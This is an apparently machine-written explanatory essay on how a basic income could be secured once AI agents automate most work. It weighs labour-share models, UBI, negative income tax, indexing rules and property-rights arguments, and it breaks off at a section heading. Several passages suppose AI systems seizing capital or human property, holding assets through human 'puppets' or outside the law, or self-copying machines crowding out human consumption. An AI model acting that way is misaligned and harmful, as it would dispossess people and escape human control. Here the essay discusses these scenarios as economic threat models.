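# How a basic living standard could be guaranteed in an economy of automated agents

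## How people earn a living now and what full automation would change

Most people live on their own pay or on support funded by other people's pay, such as a parent's or partner's earnings, a state pension, or a benefit funded largely by taxes on wages. Automated agents could undermine this arrangement. They are AI systems, with or without robot bodies, that produce, trade, invest or do other economic activity with little human direction. If they came to do nearly all paid work, and did it for less than a person needs to live on, employers would have little reason to pay people, and governments would lose much of the payroll they now tax. Economists, lawyers and political theorists disagree considerably about how law and politics could still secure everyone a basic living.

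### Wages, property and transfers

Households get income from three main sources: compensation (wages and salaries plus employers' contributions to pensions and insurance), property income such as interest, dividends and rent, and transfers, which are mostly pensions and other state benefits. Personal income in the United States rose by $115.1 billion in July 2026, mainly because of increases in compensation, government social benefits and receipts on assets, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Personal Income and Outlays, July 2026* (2026). Americans saved 3.0 per cent of their after-tax income that month. At that rate, a household would need about 33 years to save one year's after-tax income, before any return on the money, so few wage earners are on course to replace their wages with property income.

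Economists call the part of income that goes to workers the labour share, and the part that goes to owners of capital the capital share. American workers received 53.0 per cent of the output of nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The series excludes farms, government, non-profit bodies and households, and the businesses it covers produce about 76 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP). The remaining 47 per cent of these businesses' output is only loosely the capital share, because firms use some of it to replace worn-out equipment and pay taxes on production before their owners receive any profit.

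Labour income has grown more slowly than output per hour worldwide, not only in the United States. UN News, in *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers’ share of wealth* (2024), reported International Labour Organization findings that global output per hour grew by 58 per cent between 2004 and 2024, while labour income grew by 53 per cent.

A shift of a few points from labour to capital matters because people don't own capital in proportion to their work. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, point out that each person has only one brain but can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to their children. They cite American figures for the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same amount to 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9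 for publicly traded shares.

### What counts as a basic living standard

In absolute terms, a basic living standard is enough food, housing, heating, clothing and medical care to live on, whatever anyone else has. The American poverty line is an absolute standard. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set it for 2026 at $15,960 a year for one person and $33,000 for a household of four (*U.S. Federal Poverty Guidelines Used to Determine Financial Eligibility for Certain Programs*, 2026). HHS updates it each year in line with the previous year's rise in consumer prices (HHS, official notice, 2026). In relative terms, a basic living standard is a share of typical income. The European Union, for example, counts people as at risk of poverty when their income falls below 60 per cent of their country's median.

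The two definitions diverge slowly at ordinary rates of growth. If typical income grows by 2 per cent a year in real terms, a floor that starts at half of typical income and then rises only with prices is still worth about a third of typical income after twenty years. With growth of 10 per cent a year, it is worth about 7 per cent of typical income. People living on the floor income could still buy their basket, provided that competition for land and energy had not driven up its price, but a new medical treatment priced for the typical patient would cost far more than they could afford.

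Typical income is also an unreliable benchmark for an income floor in an automated economy. If wages collapsed while owners of capital grew rich, the median income could fall even as the average soared, and a floor tied to the median would fall with it. Growiec and colleagues therefore consider indexing the payment to total output or the stock of capital instead, so that it rises automatically as these grow. They warn that a fixed cash sum would quickly become irrelevant in a growing economy.

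### Four scenarios for the labour share

Growiec and colleagues work out what happens to wages from a production function, a formula that relates an economy's output to its inputs:

Y = F(K, S), where S = G(H, AI)

Y is output. K is physical capital, which here includes computer chips and robots as well as buildings and ordinary machines. S is the cognitive input, the instructions that direct the machines, and it comes from human work (H), from AI software, or from both. Growiec and colleagues treat K and S as complements, because idle machines produce nothing and neither do instructions with no machine to carry them out. What remains is how people and AI combine, and for this they offer a standard form:

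S = [β·H^ω + (1 − β)·AI^ω]^(1/ω)

β is the weight of human work in production, and ω measures how easily people and AI can replace each other. When ω is below zero, they are complements, and more AI is of limited use without more people to work with it. When ω is between zero and one, either can replace the other, and production can continue with no people at all.

A small calculation shows how much depends on the sign of ω. It assumes that human work stays at 1, β is one half, and each input is paid according to what an extra unit of it adds to output, while the quantity of AI grows.

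| Quantity of AI | Cognitive input if complements (ω = −1) | Human share of the pay for it | Cognitive input if substitutes (ω = 1) | Human share of the pay for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 1.8 | 90% | 5 | 10% |
| 99 | 1.98 | 99% | 50 | 1% |

If AI and human work are complements, even 99 times as much AI less than doubles the cognitive input, and people receive nearly all of the pay because their work is the bottleneck. If they are substitutes, the same amount of AI raises the input fiftyfold, and people receive a hundredth of the pay.

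In the complementary case, AI remains a tool. The owners of AI software may take a growing share of income at first, but that share shrinks towards zero as AI becomes abundant, and workers and the owners of physical capital divide output much as they did before.

Under partial automation, AI can perform some essential tasks alone, while the rest still need a person. Workers move from the automated tasks into the others, where their work is scarce relative to the machines' cheap output, so its price rises. This effect, known as Baumol's cost disease, is why a haircut costs more than it did decades ago although barbers work no faster. Labour therefore keeps a share of national income, but a national total can hide considerable hardship during the transition. Growiec and colleagues expect wages to rise in jobs made up of "weak links", tasks that are essential and hard to automate. A worker whose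 whole job an agent can do would earn no more than it costs to have the agent do it.

Under full automation that ceiling applies to everybody. Growiec and colleagues define transformative AI as AI that lets machines perform every economically valuable task better than people and without their help. In that case ω is positive for all essential tasks, AI keeps improving while the supply of human brains does not grow, and the labour share tends to zero. They argue that hardware then becomes the bottleneck, so the share of physical capital tends to one and even the share of AI software disappears, perhaps after a period in which its owners earn very high returns. The software share disappears only if the cognitive input outgrows hardware indefinitely. If the two grew at the same rate, as Growiec and colleagues assume elsewhere in their baseline, their formula would give software a constant share.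 The labour share would still tend to zero, so the difference would matter to the owners of AI companies but not to wage earners.

Wages can hold steady even if the labour share falls close to zero. If output grew tenfold while the labour share dropped from 53 to 5.3 per cent, workers would together earn as much as before. The danger to an absolute standard of living is that the cost of running an agent sets a ceiling on pay, and that cost can fall below the cost of a person's food and rent. Manual workers may keep their earnings longer than office workers, since robot bodies could be in short supply for a time. After that, income depends on ownership, and it becomes about as unequal as capital, which is much more unequally distributed.

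In these three scenarios people own the machines and the software, but in a dual economy AI systems control capital for themselves. Managers might gradually hand over that control under pressure to raise profits, or AI systems might seize it. The systems could hold assets as legal persons, through human "puppets", or outside the law. As long as AI systems respect human property, Growiec and colleagues expect both sides to accumulate capital, but the AI side to grow faster, so that the human-owned share shrinks towards zero. Inequality among people might even decline, because none of them would share in the boom. The effect on households is the same as if foreigners owned the capital, since the income goes elsewhere.

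*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a bleaker model by the economists Ely and Szentes, in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Buyers cannot perfectly tell well-functioning machines from "mutants" that copy themselves faster than one for one. In every stable outcome, the mutants spread until all economic activity is AI producing AI and human consumption is zero. This requires no theft by the machines, only that prices stop directing resources towards people. Growiec and colleagues also consider outright seizure, in which AI systems disregard human property and set human incomes as they please, but leave it out of their policy analysis because no redistributive policy would then matter.

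The framework has no dates or magnitudes, omits land and energy, and is based on the assumption that pay roughly follows contribution to output. It is useful for showing that the outcome depends on whether any essential task still needs a person.

### What a floor would cost

Paying every US resident, children included, the one-person poverty line of $15,960 a year would cost about $5.46 trillion annually, or 16.5 per cent of GDP. This estimate uses a July 2025 population of 341.8 million, from the U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026). The GDP figure is an annual rate of $33.01 trillion for the third quarter of 2026, from *Q3 2026, Advance Estimate* (2026), a summary by Republican members of Congress's Joint Economic Committee.

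That is a generous reading of the poverty line, because people who live together share rent and heating. The official line for a household of four is $8,250 per person. If everyone lived in households of four, the total would be about $2.8 trillion, or 8.5 per cent of GDP. Today the state could also lower the net cost by recovering much of the money from people who still earn, or by paying only those whose income falls short. Full automation would shrink that saving, because fewer people would have an income of their own. The money would also have to come from something other than taxes on wages.

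Economic growth would reduce the share of GDP needed to fund an income floor fixed in real terms. If real output doubled and the population stayed the same, paying everyone the one-person poverty line would take 8.3 per cent of GDP, down from 16.5 per cent now. A floor that rose in proportion to output per person would continue to take 16.5 per cent.

### Where things stand in late 2026

Hadfield and Koh describe AI agents as systems that can take a general instruction, then form and carry out complex plans, including plans that involve buying, selling and bargaining with others. Early examples date from 2025, when OpenAI released Operator, which uses a web browser by typing, clicking and scrolling, and Codex, which performs multi-step programming jobs. Growiec and colleagues report that AI models soon outgrow existing benchmarks. They cite a 2025 estimate by METR, an organisation that tests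 AI models, that the length of tasks AI can reliably perform was doubling every seven months.

US job figures do not yet show mass displacement. New claims for unemployment benefit stood at a 57-year low in November, according to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026). The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reported that employers had 7.5 million vacancies in September, hired 5.4 million people and laid off 1.6 million, about as many as in August. Output per hour rose 2.1 per cent over a full year, close to its average growth rate since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

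There are, however, some signs of change. Nonfarm businesses raised output by 2.3 per cent over that year while hours worked rose only 0.2 per cent, and firms can stop hiring long before they dismiss anyone. Business spending on equipment grew at an annual rate of 21.8 per cent in the third quarter. The labour share is at a record low, but it was falling before agents of this kind existed, so they can be at most part of the cause.

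### Five views

Some people expect existing property, markets and welfare states to be enough, since the growth from full automation would make a modest safety net easy to afford. Others want a tax-funded income floor, a minimum income that the state guarantees to everyone. This is often a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone without a means test or a duty to work. Advocates of shared ownership would rather give people capital, through a state investment fund or through universal basic capital (UBC), which provides each person with income-earning assets of their own. Others would change property law to limit who may own and sell scarce resources such as land, so that automated bidders cannot price people out of what they need to live. Pessimists think that any of these guarantees would weaken once governments and firms no longer needed people.

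## The view that property, markets and existing welfare states will be enough

Wages could collapse without living standards falling. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that full automation could push pay below what a person needs to survive. They still expect most people to become far richer, living on investments, rent and state benefits from a much larger economy. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, a company hiring engineers to bring this future about as soon as possible, so they have a commercial interest in presenting it as good, but much of what they describe already happens.

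### Living like retirees

Retired people already manage without a wage. A large share of American retirees receive Social Security, the state pension, and many also draw private pensions, interest, dividends or rent, according to the Federal Reserve's *Income and Expenses*. Their income is also steadier, with 17 per cent of retirees saying it varied from month to month, compared with 34 per cent of people who had not retired.

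In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson compared a world of vastly more capable robots to a foreign country where one plans to retire. Retirees have few skills to sell there, and it hardly matters whether they share the locals' values. They need low prices and neighbours who respect their property. Hanson argued that in such a rich economy, their retirement income should buy "a comfortable if not central place".

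Barnett and colleagues expect machines to free adults from the need to work, as they once freed children. Farming families needed their children's labour until machines raised output per hour enough for them to do without it, and childhood became a time for school and play. They point out that public social spending in developed countries has already risen from under 10 per cent of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 per cent. They also compare humanity's future to present-day Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 per cent of the workforce and citizens receive minimum pensions of over $5,700 a month.

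Growth makes a basic living standard look easy to fund. Barnett and colleagues calculate that if US output rose tenfold and tax revenue rose with it, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. Paying every resident the one-person poverty line would cost much less, under 2 per cent of GDP in an economy that size.

These comparisons are weaker than they look, because children who stopped working lived on their parents' wages, and most retirees built up their pensions and savings while working. Someone who reaches adulthood after full automation would have neither, and would have to rely on an inheritance or the state. Qatar is also a mixed example, because its citizens live well partly through state benefits that the migrants who do most of the work cannot claim. Whether a person would be in the citizen's position or the migrant's depends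 on what they own and which government recognises a duty to them.

### What growth does for small savings

Suppose a household has $10,000 in shares, and the shares grow by 15 per cent a year after inflation. Twenty years later they are worth about $164,000. Spending a cautious 4 per cent of that a year would give the household about $6,500, or 41 per cent of the current poverty line for one person. If returns stayed at 15 per cent, it could spend about $24,500 a year without reducing the principal. A household that starts with no savings would get none of this income, however fast the economy grows.

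The household also has to leave the money untouched for twenty years. If it withdraws $1,000 at the end of each year, it finishes with about $61,000 instead of $164,000. If it withdraws $1,500 a year, it finishes with the $10,000 it started with. Small savings will therefore provide enough to live on only if wages or some other income last while they grow. People who lose their jobs early would be selling their shares at the start of the boom.

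Saving more before automation arrives helps a household less if every other household does the same. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that know AI may one day take over all labour. If it does, households receive control of the AI workers in proportion to their wealth, so a household that is 10 per cent richer gets 10 per cent more of them. Each household therefore has a reason to save more than its neighbours, but when all of them do so, nobody gets ahead and everyone has consumed less. In the baseline cases, one-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent without this competition.

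The race is zero-sum because Maresca fixes the total amount of labour, human or AI. Maresca also assumes that productivity grows by 30 per cent a year once AI arrives, so even a small share would soon buy a great deal. But a household with no wealth would control no AI labour.

### Who owns shares and who owns nothing

Share ownership is common in the United States, but most owners have little. Gallup found in April 2026 that 58 per cent of adults owned stock, including through funds and retirement accounts, as The Motley Fool reported. The figure was 62 per cent a year earlier, according to Gallup's *What Percentage of Americans Own Stock?* (2025). Yet the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026) shows that the poorer half of households held only 1.1 per cent of household-owned shares and fund holdings in the first quarter of 2026. About a quarter of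 Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, as Trammell and Patel note in *Capital in the 22nd Century*.

The poorer half of households held $3.4 trillion in financial assets of all kinds in the same quarter, according to the Federal Reserve's *Financial Assets Held by the Bottom 50%* (2026). The richest 0.1 per cent held nearly four times as much in shares and mutual funds alone, $13.3 trillion, according to its *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026).

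If the poorer half of households contains about half the population, $3.4 trillion is roughly $20,000 a person, which yields $800 a year at 4 per cent. At that rate, an income at the one-person poverty line would require about $399,000 of capital, or twenty times as much. Growth of 15 per cent a year would close that gap in 21 or 22 years, so the optimists' arithmetic is not absurd even for this group, on average. But that average includes both people with modest retirement accounts and people with nothing.

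People also own different kinds of assets, and automation would raise the value of some more than others. Trammell and Patel point out that real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, mostly in their own homes. They argue that an ordinary house in Kansas City does not help make chips, robots or energy, and that the very rich will not want to live in it. The house would still give its owner somewhere to live, a considerable part of a basic living standard, but it would not bring in cash for food and medicine.

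Trammell and Patel expect the biggest gains to go to new companies built around AI, which small savers usually can't buy into until they list on a stock exchange. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent now. The rich also tend to save more of their income and earn higher returns. In the past, abundant capital lowered returns and raised wages, which limited inequality. Trammell and Patel think this would stop once machines could fully replace workers, although better financial technology might let small savers pool their money and gain access to more high-return investments.

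The difficulty is greater between countries. Poor countries have often grown faster than rich ones by importing machines and know-how that make their plentiful labour more productive. Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would remove this way of catching up, leaving each country's relative income per person roughly in proportion to the capital it started with, except in countries with especially useful natural resources. A government would also have little to tax if its residents owned few machines and few were located in the country. Barnett and colleagues concede that people who own almost nothing before full automation "may live dreary lives, and perhaps even starve". They consider this risk quite small, but make that claim only about citizens of high-income democracies.

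### Why automated agents might respect human property

Savings are only useful if other people, and perhaps AI systems, respect the owner's claim to them. Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that AI systems allowed to own property would have a selfish reason to leave human property alone. If some of them seized all human property, the others would worry that theirs could be taken next. Investment and trade would shrink, and the seized property would be worth less than the functioning economy it came from.

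Assadi gives the example of Alaska, where total wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war against them. Assadi argues that they don't take this wealth mainly because nobody's property would seem safe afterwards.

In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (AXRP, 2026), Assadi said that humans could be "pure rentiers", living entirely on what they own. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also propose letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue, so that repeated trade benefits both sides more than conflict. Unlike theirs, Assadi's version doesn't depend on AI systems wanting to buy human labour.

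Assadi names several conditions under which the argument fails. A single dominant system would have nobody to reassure. Systems that coordinated almost perfectly could seize human property and still trust one another. Systems might also settle on a rule that protects only property owned by an AI, so that robbing people would set no precedent that threatened them. Assadi thinks that gradual integration into firms and markets makes these outcomes less likely, and in January 2026 put the chance of a runaway software explosion at 5 to 10 per cent. This estimate matters a great deal because historical precedent is less reassuring when a much stronger society arrives suddenly. Assadi's example is the British colonisation of Tasmania, which ended in the near-total dispossession of the people who lived there.

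Even if property stays secure, AI systems that can save may come to own most of it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the argument that people will slowly lose all influence as machines replace them, offers three replies:

- If AI systems earn no wages, all income is capital income and goes to human owners.
- If they do earn wages, competition from new copies may push their pay down to the cost of running them.
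- If their pay stays high, governments can tax it at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people.

The first two replies protect humanity's overall share of income, but not any particular household's share. According to the critique itself, only "a small fraction" of humans would own significant capital, and economic power would become highly concentrated.

Only the third reply offers anything to people without assets, and it is in tension with the case for secure property, since a heavy enough tax would seem much like seizure to those paying it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks a moderate tax would be tolerable. Patel's *Give AIs a stake in the future* compares AI systems to working Americans on six-figure salaries, who pay roughly a fifth of their income to old people because doing so is easier than emigrating or breaking the law. Patel adds that these workers might well leave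 if the rate were 99 per cent.

### Comparative advantage and its limits

Some people doubt that wages would collapse in the first place, because even a worker who is worse at everything can gain from trade. Economists call this comparative advantage. Suppose an agent and a person can each produce the following in an hour:

| | Pages translated | Drawings made |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 100 | 100 |
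| Person | 10 | 2 |

The agent is better at both tasks, but translating a page takes the person only as long as a fifth of a drawing, while it takes the agent as long as a whole one. So the person should translate. Both gain if they trade ten pages for five drawings. The person gets five drawings for an hour's work instead of two, and the agent spends three minutes drawing instead of six minutes translating.

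Pethokoukis (2022), in *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI*, put this argument to Korinek, of the University of Virginia. Korinek replied that the theory shows exchange can benefit both sides, but does not show that the terms will give people enough to live on.

In the example, nobody would pay the translator more for ten pages, an hour's work, than the cost of the six minutes an agent needs to produce them. If an agent costs $1 an hour to run, the translator can earn at most 10 cents an hour, or $200 for a 2,000-hour year. The cost of a poverty-line basket would have to fall by nearly 99 per cent for that to be enough. But if a shortage of chips kept the price of an agent at $200 an hour, the translator could earn up to $20 an hour. Comparative advantage therefore protects living standards only while agents are expensive, or while there are tasks at which people are nearly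 as good as agents.

Korinek also expects poorer countries to suffer more, because their comparative advantage is in labour. If machines displace that labour, these countries' exports will buy fewer imports.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, argues that the labour share is unlikely to fall to zero. It would reach zero if machines could replace people perfectly at every task. Otherwise, capital would have to keep growing faster than labour without limit, and investors will pay for that only if the return always covers depreciation and their reward for waiting. Fast progress makes this harder because equipment becomes obsolete sooner. If investors want 4 per cent a year and a chip loses 30 per cent of its value annually, the chip must earn 34 per cent of its price every year. Land shortages could also reduce returns. Albrecht therefore thinks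 the capital share might rise to 60 or 70 per cent and stop there.

That would be a good outcome for workers as a group. If output rose tenfold and the labour share fell from 53 to 30 per cent, total pay would be more than five times what it is now. But Albrecht's model treats labour as a single quantity and doesn't show who earns what, so some workers could still lose everything. Albrecht's first condition, perfect replacement at every task, is also close to what Trammell and Patel mean by full automation, so they disagree largely about whether and when the economy will get there.

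### Insurance, charity and the state

Hanson is optimistic about humanity as a whole but warns that most people own little besides their ability to earn wages and might starve without charity or insurance. In *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson proposes a fund that would buy shares, bonds and property around the world and split each unit into two claims. One becomes a full unit if automation suddenly takes most jobs before a set date, for example if the share of people in the labour force drops from over 35 per cent to under 10 per cent within ten years. The other becomes a full unit otherwise. Workers would buy the first kind, and investors who doubt mass automation is coming would buy the second. Real assets back every claim, so workers wouldn't depend on an insurer that could go bankrupt.

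Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1 per cent annual risk of losing it would cost about $300 a year. But that premium would cover only one year's pay. Replacing the wage permanently would take $750,000 at a 4 per cent return, so the fair premium would be about $7,500 a year, a quarter of the worker's income. The premium would be lower if returns rose sharply after automation, but the poorest workers would still be the least able to afford it.

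Charity might fill the gap if the rich had a reason to keep giving. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, describe a "philanthropic equilibrium" in which the owners of robots cooperate only with owners who make an annual gift to everyone else. Suppose each owner gains $10 million a year from dealing with the others, and the expected gift is $2 million. An owner who gives keeps $8 million, while one who refuses is shut out and gets nothing. Anyone who keeps dealing with a refuser is shut out too. All the owners therefore give, even if none of them cares about the recipients.

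The owners would all be better off if they dropped the condition together, since each would keep the full $10 million. The recipients have no part in the bargain and nothing to withhold. Trammell and Ho think that a renegotiation among the wealthy, or some shock to the pattern of past behaviour, could end the arrangement. If a few large owners skipped a year and nobody punished them, for instance, the rest would have little reason to continue. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on the arrangement.

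Trammell and Ho see a similar logic behind taxation, where wealthy taxpayers fund the courts that force each of them to pay. Developed countries already support many elderly, disabled and destitute people whose labour has little market value, so Trammell and Ho do not conclude that welfare states must fail.

Even a government that wanted to keep paying would have to change its laws. Payroll taxes fund most of American Social Security, so Barnett and colleagues' $150,000 payments depend on new taxes on capital that raise a similar share of output. Congress would also have to extend the pension to people who had never worked, and a pension that starts at 18 is effectively a basic income for adults.

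## The view that a tax-funded income floor is the answer

A tax-funded income floor would support people who do not benefit from rising asset prices, because a monthly payment reaches even those with no savings or paid work. Supporters also like that the present owners would keep the machines and the state would only have to tax the income the machines produce.

Several people who build or fund AI have endorsed the idea. In April 2026 Elon Musk, who runs the car and robot maker Tesla, called for a "universal high income" paid by federal cheque (The Washington Times, 2026). Musk argued that it would not cause inflation, because AI and robots would increase the supply of goods and services by far more than the payments increased the money supply. That is plausible for anything robots can make more of, but less so for land. Trammell and Ho also list the investor Vinod Khosla and the AI researcher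 Geoffrey Hinton as supporters of a UBI. According to Rogelberg's *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional* (2026), the British minister Jason Stockwood has backed a UBI to cushion job losses from AI.

In a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, CEO of the AI company Anthropic, proposed first collecting better data on job losses, then giving firms incentives to keep workers, and introducing a UBI only if demand for labour falls permanently (Fortune, 2026). He suggested that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for it, and he expects fast growth to supply the tax base, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income*.

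These endorsements cost the endorsers little until a legislature writes the tax to fund a UBI. The prospect of a UBI helps companies that sell automation, because it makes automation easier to accept. The companies also disagree on the remedy. According to the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in May 2026 that fixed cash payments alone would not be enough, and he now prefers to give people a stake in AI-driven wealth.

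BIEN also quotes the former US labour secretary Robert Reich, who argues that AI companies will need customers with money to spend. This argument works in a slump, when factories stand idle for lack of buyers, but is weaker under full automation. A company that pays $100 in tax and gets it back as $100 of sales has given its goods away, and it could sell to other owners of capital instead. People's need for the money is a stronger argument for a floor than companies' need for customers.

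### Cash for everyone, or only for those who fall short

A UBI has to be regular as well as universal, but governments that give cash to everyone often don't do so regularly. Taiwan's government sent every resident NT$6,000 in 2023 and NT$10,000 (a little over $300) in 2025, and lawmakers proposed another NT$10,000 in 2026 (Prochazka 2026, *Taiwan is considering more universal cash. It should be permanent*). Residents can't plan around this money because each round needs a new political decision, though one bill would make the payments automatic.

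A negative income tax, which the economist Milton Friedman popularised in the 1960s, pays only people whose income falls below a set level. People with no income receive the full guarantee, and the state withdraws part of it as they earn. The table below uses a guarantee of $16,000, close to the US poverty line for one person, and a withdrawal rate of 50 per cent. It compares this scheme with a UBI of the same size combined with a 50 per cent tax on earnings.

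| Earnings | Negative income tax payment | Total income | UBI | Tax on earnings | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $16,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 | $0 | $16,000 |
| $8,000 | $12,000 | $20,000 | $16,000 | $4,000 | $20,000 |
| $16,000 | $8,000 | $24,000 | $16,000 | $8,000 | $24,000 |
| $24,000 | $4,000 | $28,000 | $16,000 | $12,000 | $28,000 |
| $32,000 | $0 | $32,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 | $32,000 |

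Each person ends up with the same income under either scheme, but the UBI looks far more expensive. Suppose a country consists of the five people in the table and five others who earn more. The negative income tax costs $40,000. The UBI costs $160,000, although $120,000 of that comes back in tax if each of the five higher earners pays an extra $16,000. If automation then eliminates all ten people's earnings, both schemes cost $160,000 and none of it comes back through tax on wages.

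At a withdrawal rate of 50 per cent, people keep only half of each extra dollar they earn. Cutting the rate to 25 per cent would let them keep three-quarters, but payments would then continue up to earnings of $64,000, and the scheme would cost much more.

The two schemes also differ in administration. A negative income tax requires the tax office to know everyone's current income. In an automated economy, that would have to include dividends, rents and capital gains, or a millionaire with no wage would collect the full guarantee. Under a UBI, everyone gets the payment first and the tax office accounts for their income later, so someone who loses a job in March already has the money in April.

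Neither scheme reduces inequality much except through the taxes that fund it. Growiec and colleagues point out that adding the same sum to everyone's income leaves the variance of incomes unchanged. If one person has $10,000 and another has $1 million, giving each $16,000 makes a great difference to the first, but the gap between them is still $990,000.

### Services instead of cash

Under universal basic services, the state provides necessities for free. Trammell and Ho describe this as a Nordic welfare state that also covers food and housing, which Norway and Sweden do not currently provide to everyone.

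Health care is the clearest case for providing services instead of cash, because people's needs differ so much. A flat payment of $16,000 is more than a healthy person needs for medicine and far too little for someone who needs a $200,000 operation. Insurance can close that gap, but then the floor depends on what insurers charge. The state can also buy or build some things more cheaply in bulk. If the price of a service rises, the government pays the increase, as long as it maintains the quality.

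The case for state provision is weaker for food, because people differ in what they want to eat and shops already supply it well. A household with cash can also change supplier when the quality drops, while one in state housing may have nowhere else to go. Many welfare states already provide health care and schools directly and give cash for other needs, and a floor for an automated economy could do the same.

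### Payments that start when unemployment rises

Governments do not have to decide today whether mass automation is coming. They could pass a law now that starts payments if the labour market deteriorates. In its June 2026 economic policy framework, Anthropic (2026) ties support to the US unemployment rate:

- At about 5 per cent, the government would set up investment accounts and insure workers against having to take lower-paid jobs.
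- At about 10 per cent, it would extend unemployment insurance automatically. It would also make monthly payments to displaced workers who had exhausted their insurance and to new entrants who had searched for work without success.
- Above historic highs, it would turn to new taxes and lasting redistribution, with a UBI among the options, according to The Decoder's summary.

Anthropic is less sure of the last stage. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls mass unemployment "novel economic territory" and lists basic income alongside state investment funds and equity-sharing schemes.

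The United States already has a trigger of this kind. Since 1970 its Extended Benefits programme has lengthened unemployment insurance in states with high unemployment. Anthropic notes that the programme's triggers can fire late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Many states also run the insurance on old computer systems that took months to deliver those extensions during the pandemic. An automatic payment therefore needs a law, working software and an up-to-date register of residents.

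The unemployment rate is a poor trigger for responding to permanent automation, because it counts only people who are looking for work. Suppose that out of 100 adults, 60 have jobs and three are looking for one, so the unemployment rate is 4.8 per cent. If a third of the 60 workers lose their jobs and see no point in looking for others, the rate rises to only 7 per cent, which is still below the 10 per cent trigger. Anthropic recommends also watching labour force participation, underemployment, wages and the labour share. A law could use the share of adults in work, adjusted for ageing, as a second trigger, so that discouraged workers would count.

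Payments that require people to search for work make sense in a recession, but they would be pointless and humiliating if there were no jobs to find. Anthropic acknowledges that some short-term measures could make a permanent shift worse by entrenching the link between income and employment, and expects to phase them out in that case.

### Stopping people from selling their future payments

At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a permanent payment of $15,960 a year is worth about $319,000 today. If the law allowed it, lenders would offer people a large sum now in exchange for their future payments. Some people would invest the money well, but others would lose it to a bad investment, a fraud or an addiction. The state would then have to let them go hungry or pay them twice.

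Trammell and Ho suggest that governments might therefore restrict borrowing against a UBI, as American law already forbids borrowing against Social Security. To work, such a restriction would also have to stop creditors from seizing the payments when someone defaults on an ordinary loan.

Banning people from pledging their payments would take away a way to raise capital. Someone who wants to buy a home or start a business may have more use for $50,000 at once than for $16,000 a year. A compromise would let people pledge a limited part of the payment for a limited time. Pledging a quarter of it for five years, for example, would raise up to about $17,000 at 5 per cent interest and leave them with $12,000 a year. That amount would have to be enough to live on, so the state would have to set the full payment somewhat above the bare minimum.

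### How the payment should grow

The rule for raising the payment each year could eventually matter more than its starting level. The US poverty line for one person is about 17 per cent of output per head. If a payment set at that line rises only with prices while output per head grows by 10 per cent a year after inflation, the payment will fall to about 2.5 per cent of output per head after 20 years, because output per head will be 6.7 times larger.

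The table compares three rules over those 20 years in today's dollars, assuming that capital's share of income doubles from 47 to 94 per cent as machines replace workers.

| Payment rises with | Payment after 20 years | Share of output per head | Share of capital income it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | $15,960 | 2.5% | 3% |
| Output per head | $107,000 | 17% | 18% |
| Capital income per head | $215,000 | 33% | 35% |

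Indexing the floor to prices protects an absolute standard of living if the price index tracks what poor people buy. It is also the cheapest rule and the easiest to keep in a recession, but recipients would gain nothing from growth.

Indexing payments to output keeps recipients' incomes growing at the same rate as the average. But the burden on owners would fall from 35 per cent of capital income at the start to 18 per cent at the end, because capital income would grow faster than output. Indexing payments to capital income keeps the burden at 35 per cent and gives recipients the difference. It also suits a state that relies on capital taxes, since revenue and payments would rise together. Growiec and colleagues argue that a UBI funded by capital taxes needs this rule to keep inequality down in the long run.

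Capital income is volatile, however. If profits fell by 30 per cent in a bad year, a payment tied directly to them would fall by the same proportion, and people who lived on it would have no other income to make up the loss. A government could instead promise the higher of two amounts, one linked to prices and the other to capital income, and build up a reserve in good years to cover the difference. Britain's state pension uses a rule of this type, rising each year by the highest of price inflation, wage growth and 2.5 per cent. That rule would need rewriting for an economy without wages, because the wage link would have no effect.

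Growiec and colleagues expect capital owners to lobby for a UBI that grows more slowly than output and capital income. If the payment grew by 9 per cent a year while output grew by 10, recipients would be better off every year and might not object, but after 20 years their payment would be 17 per cent smaller than one that had kept pace with output.

### What cash trials have found

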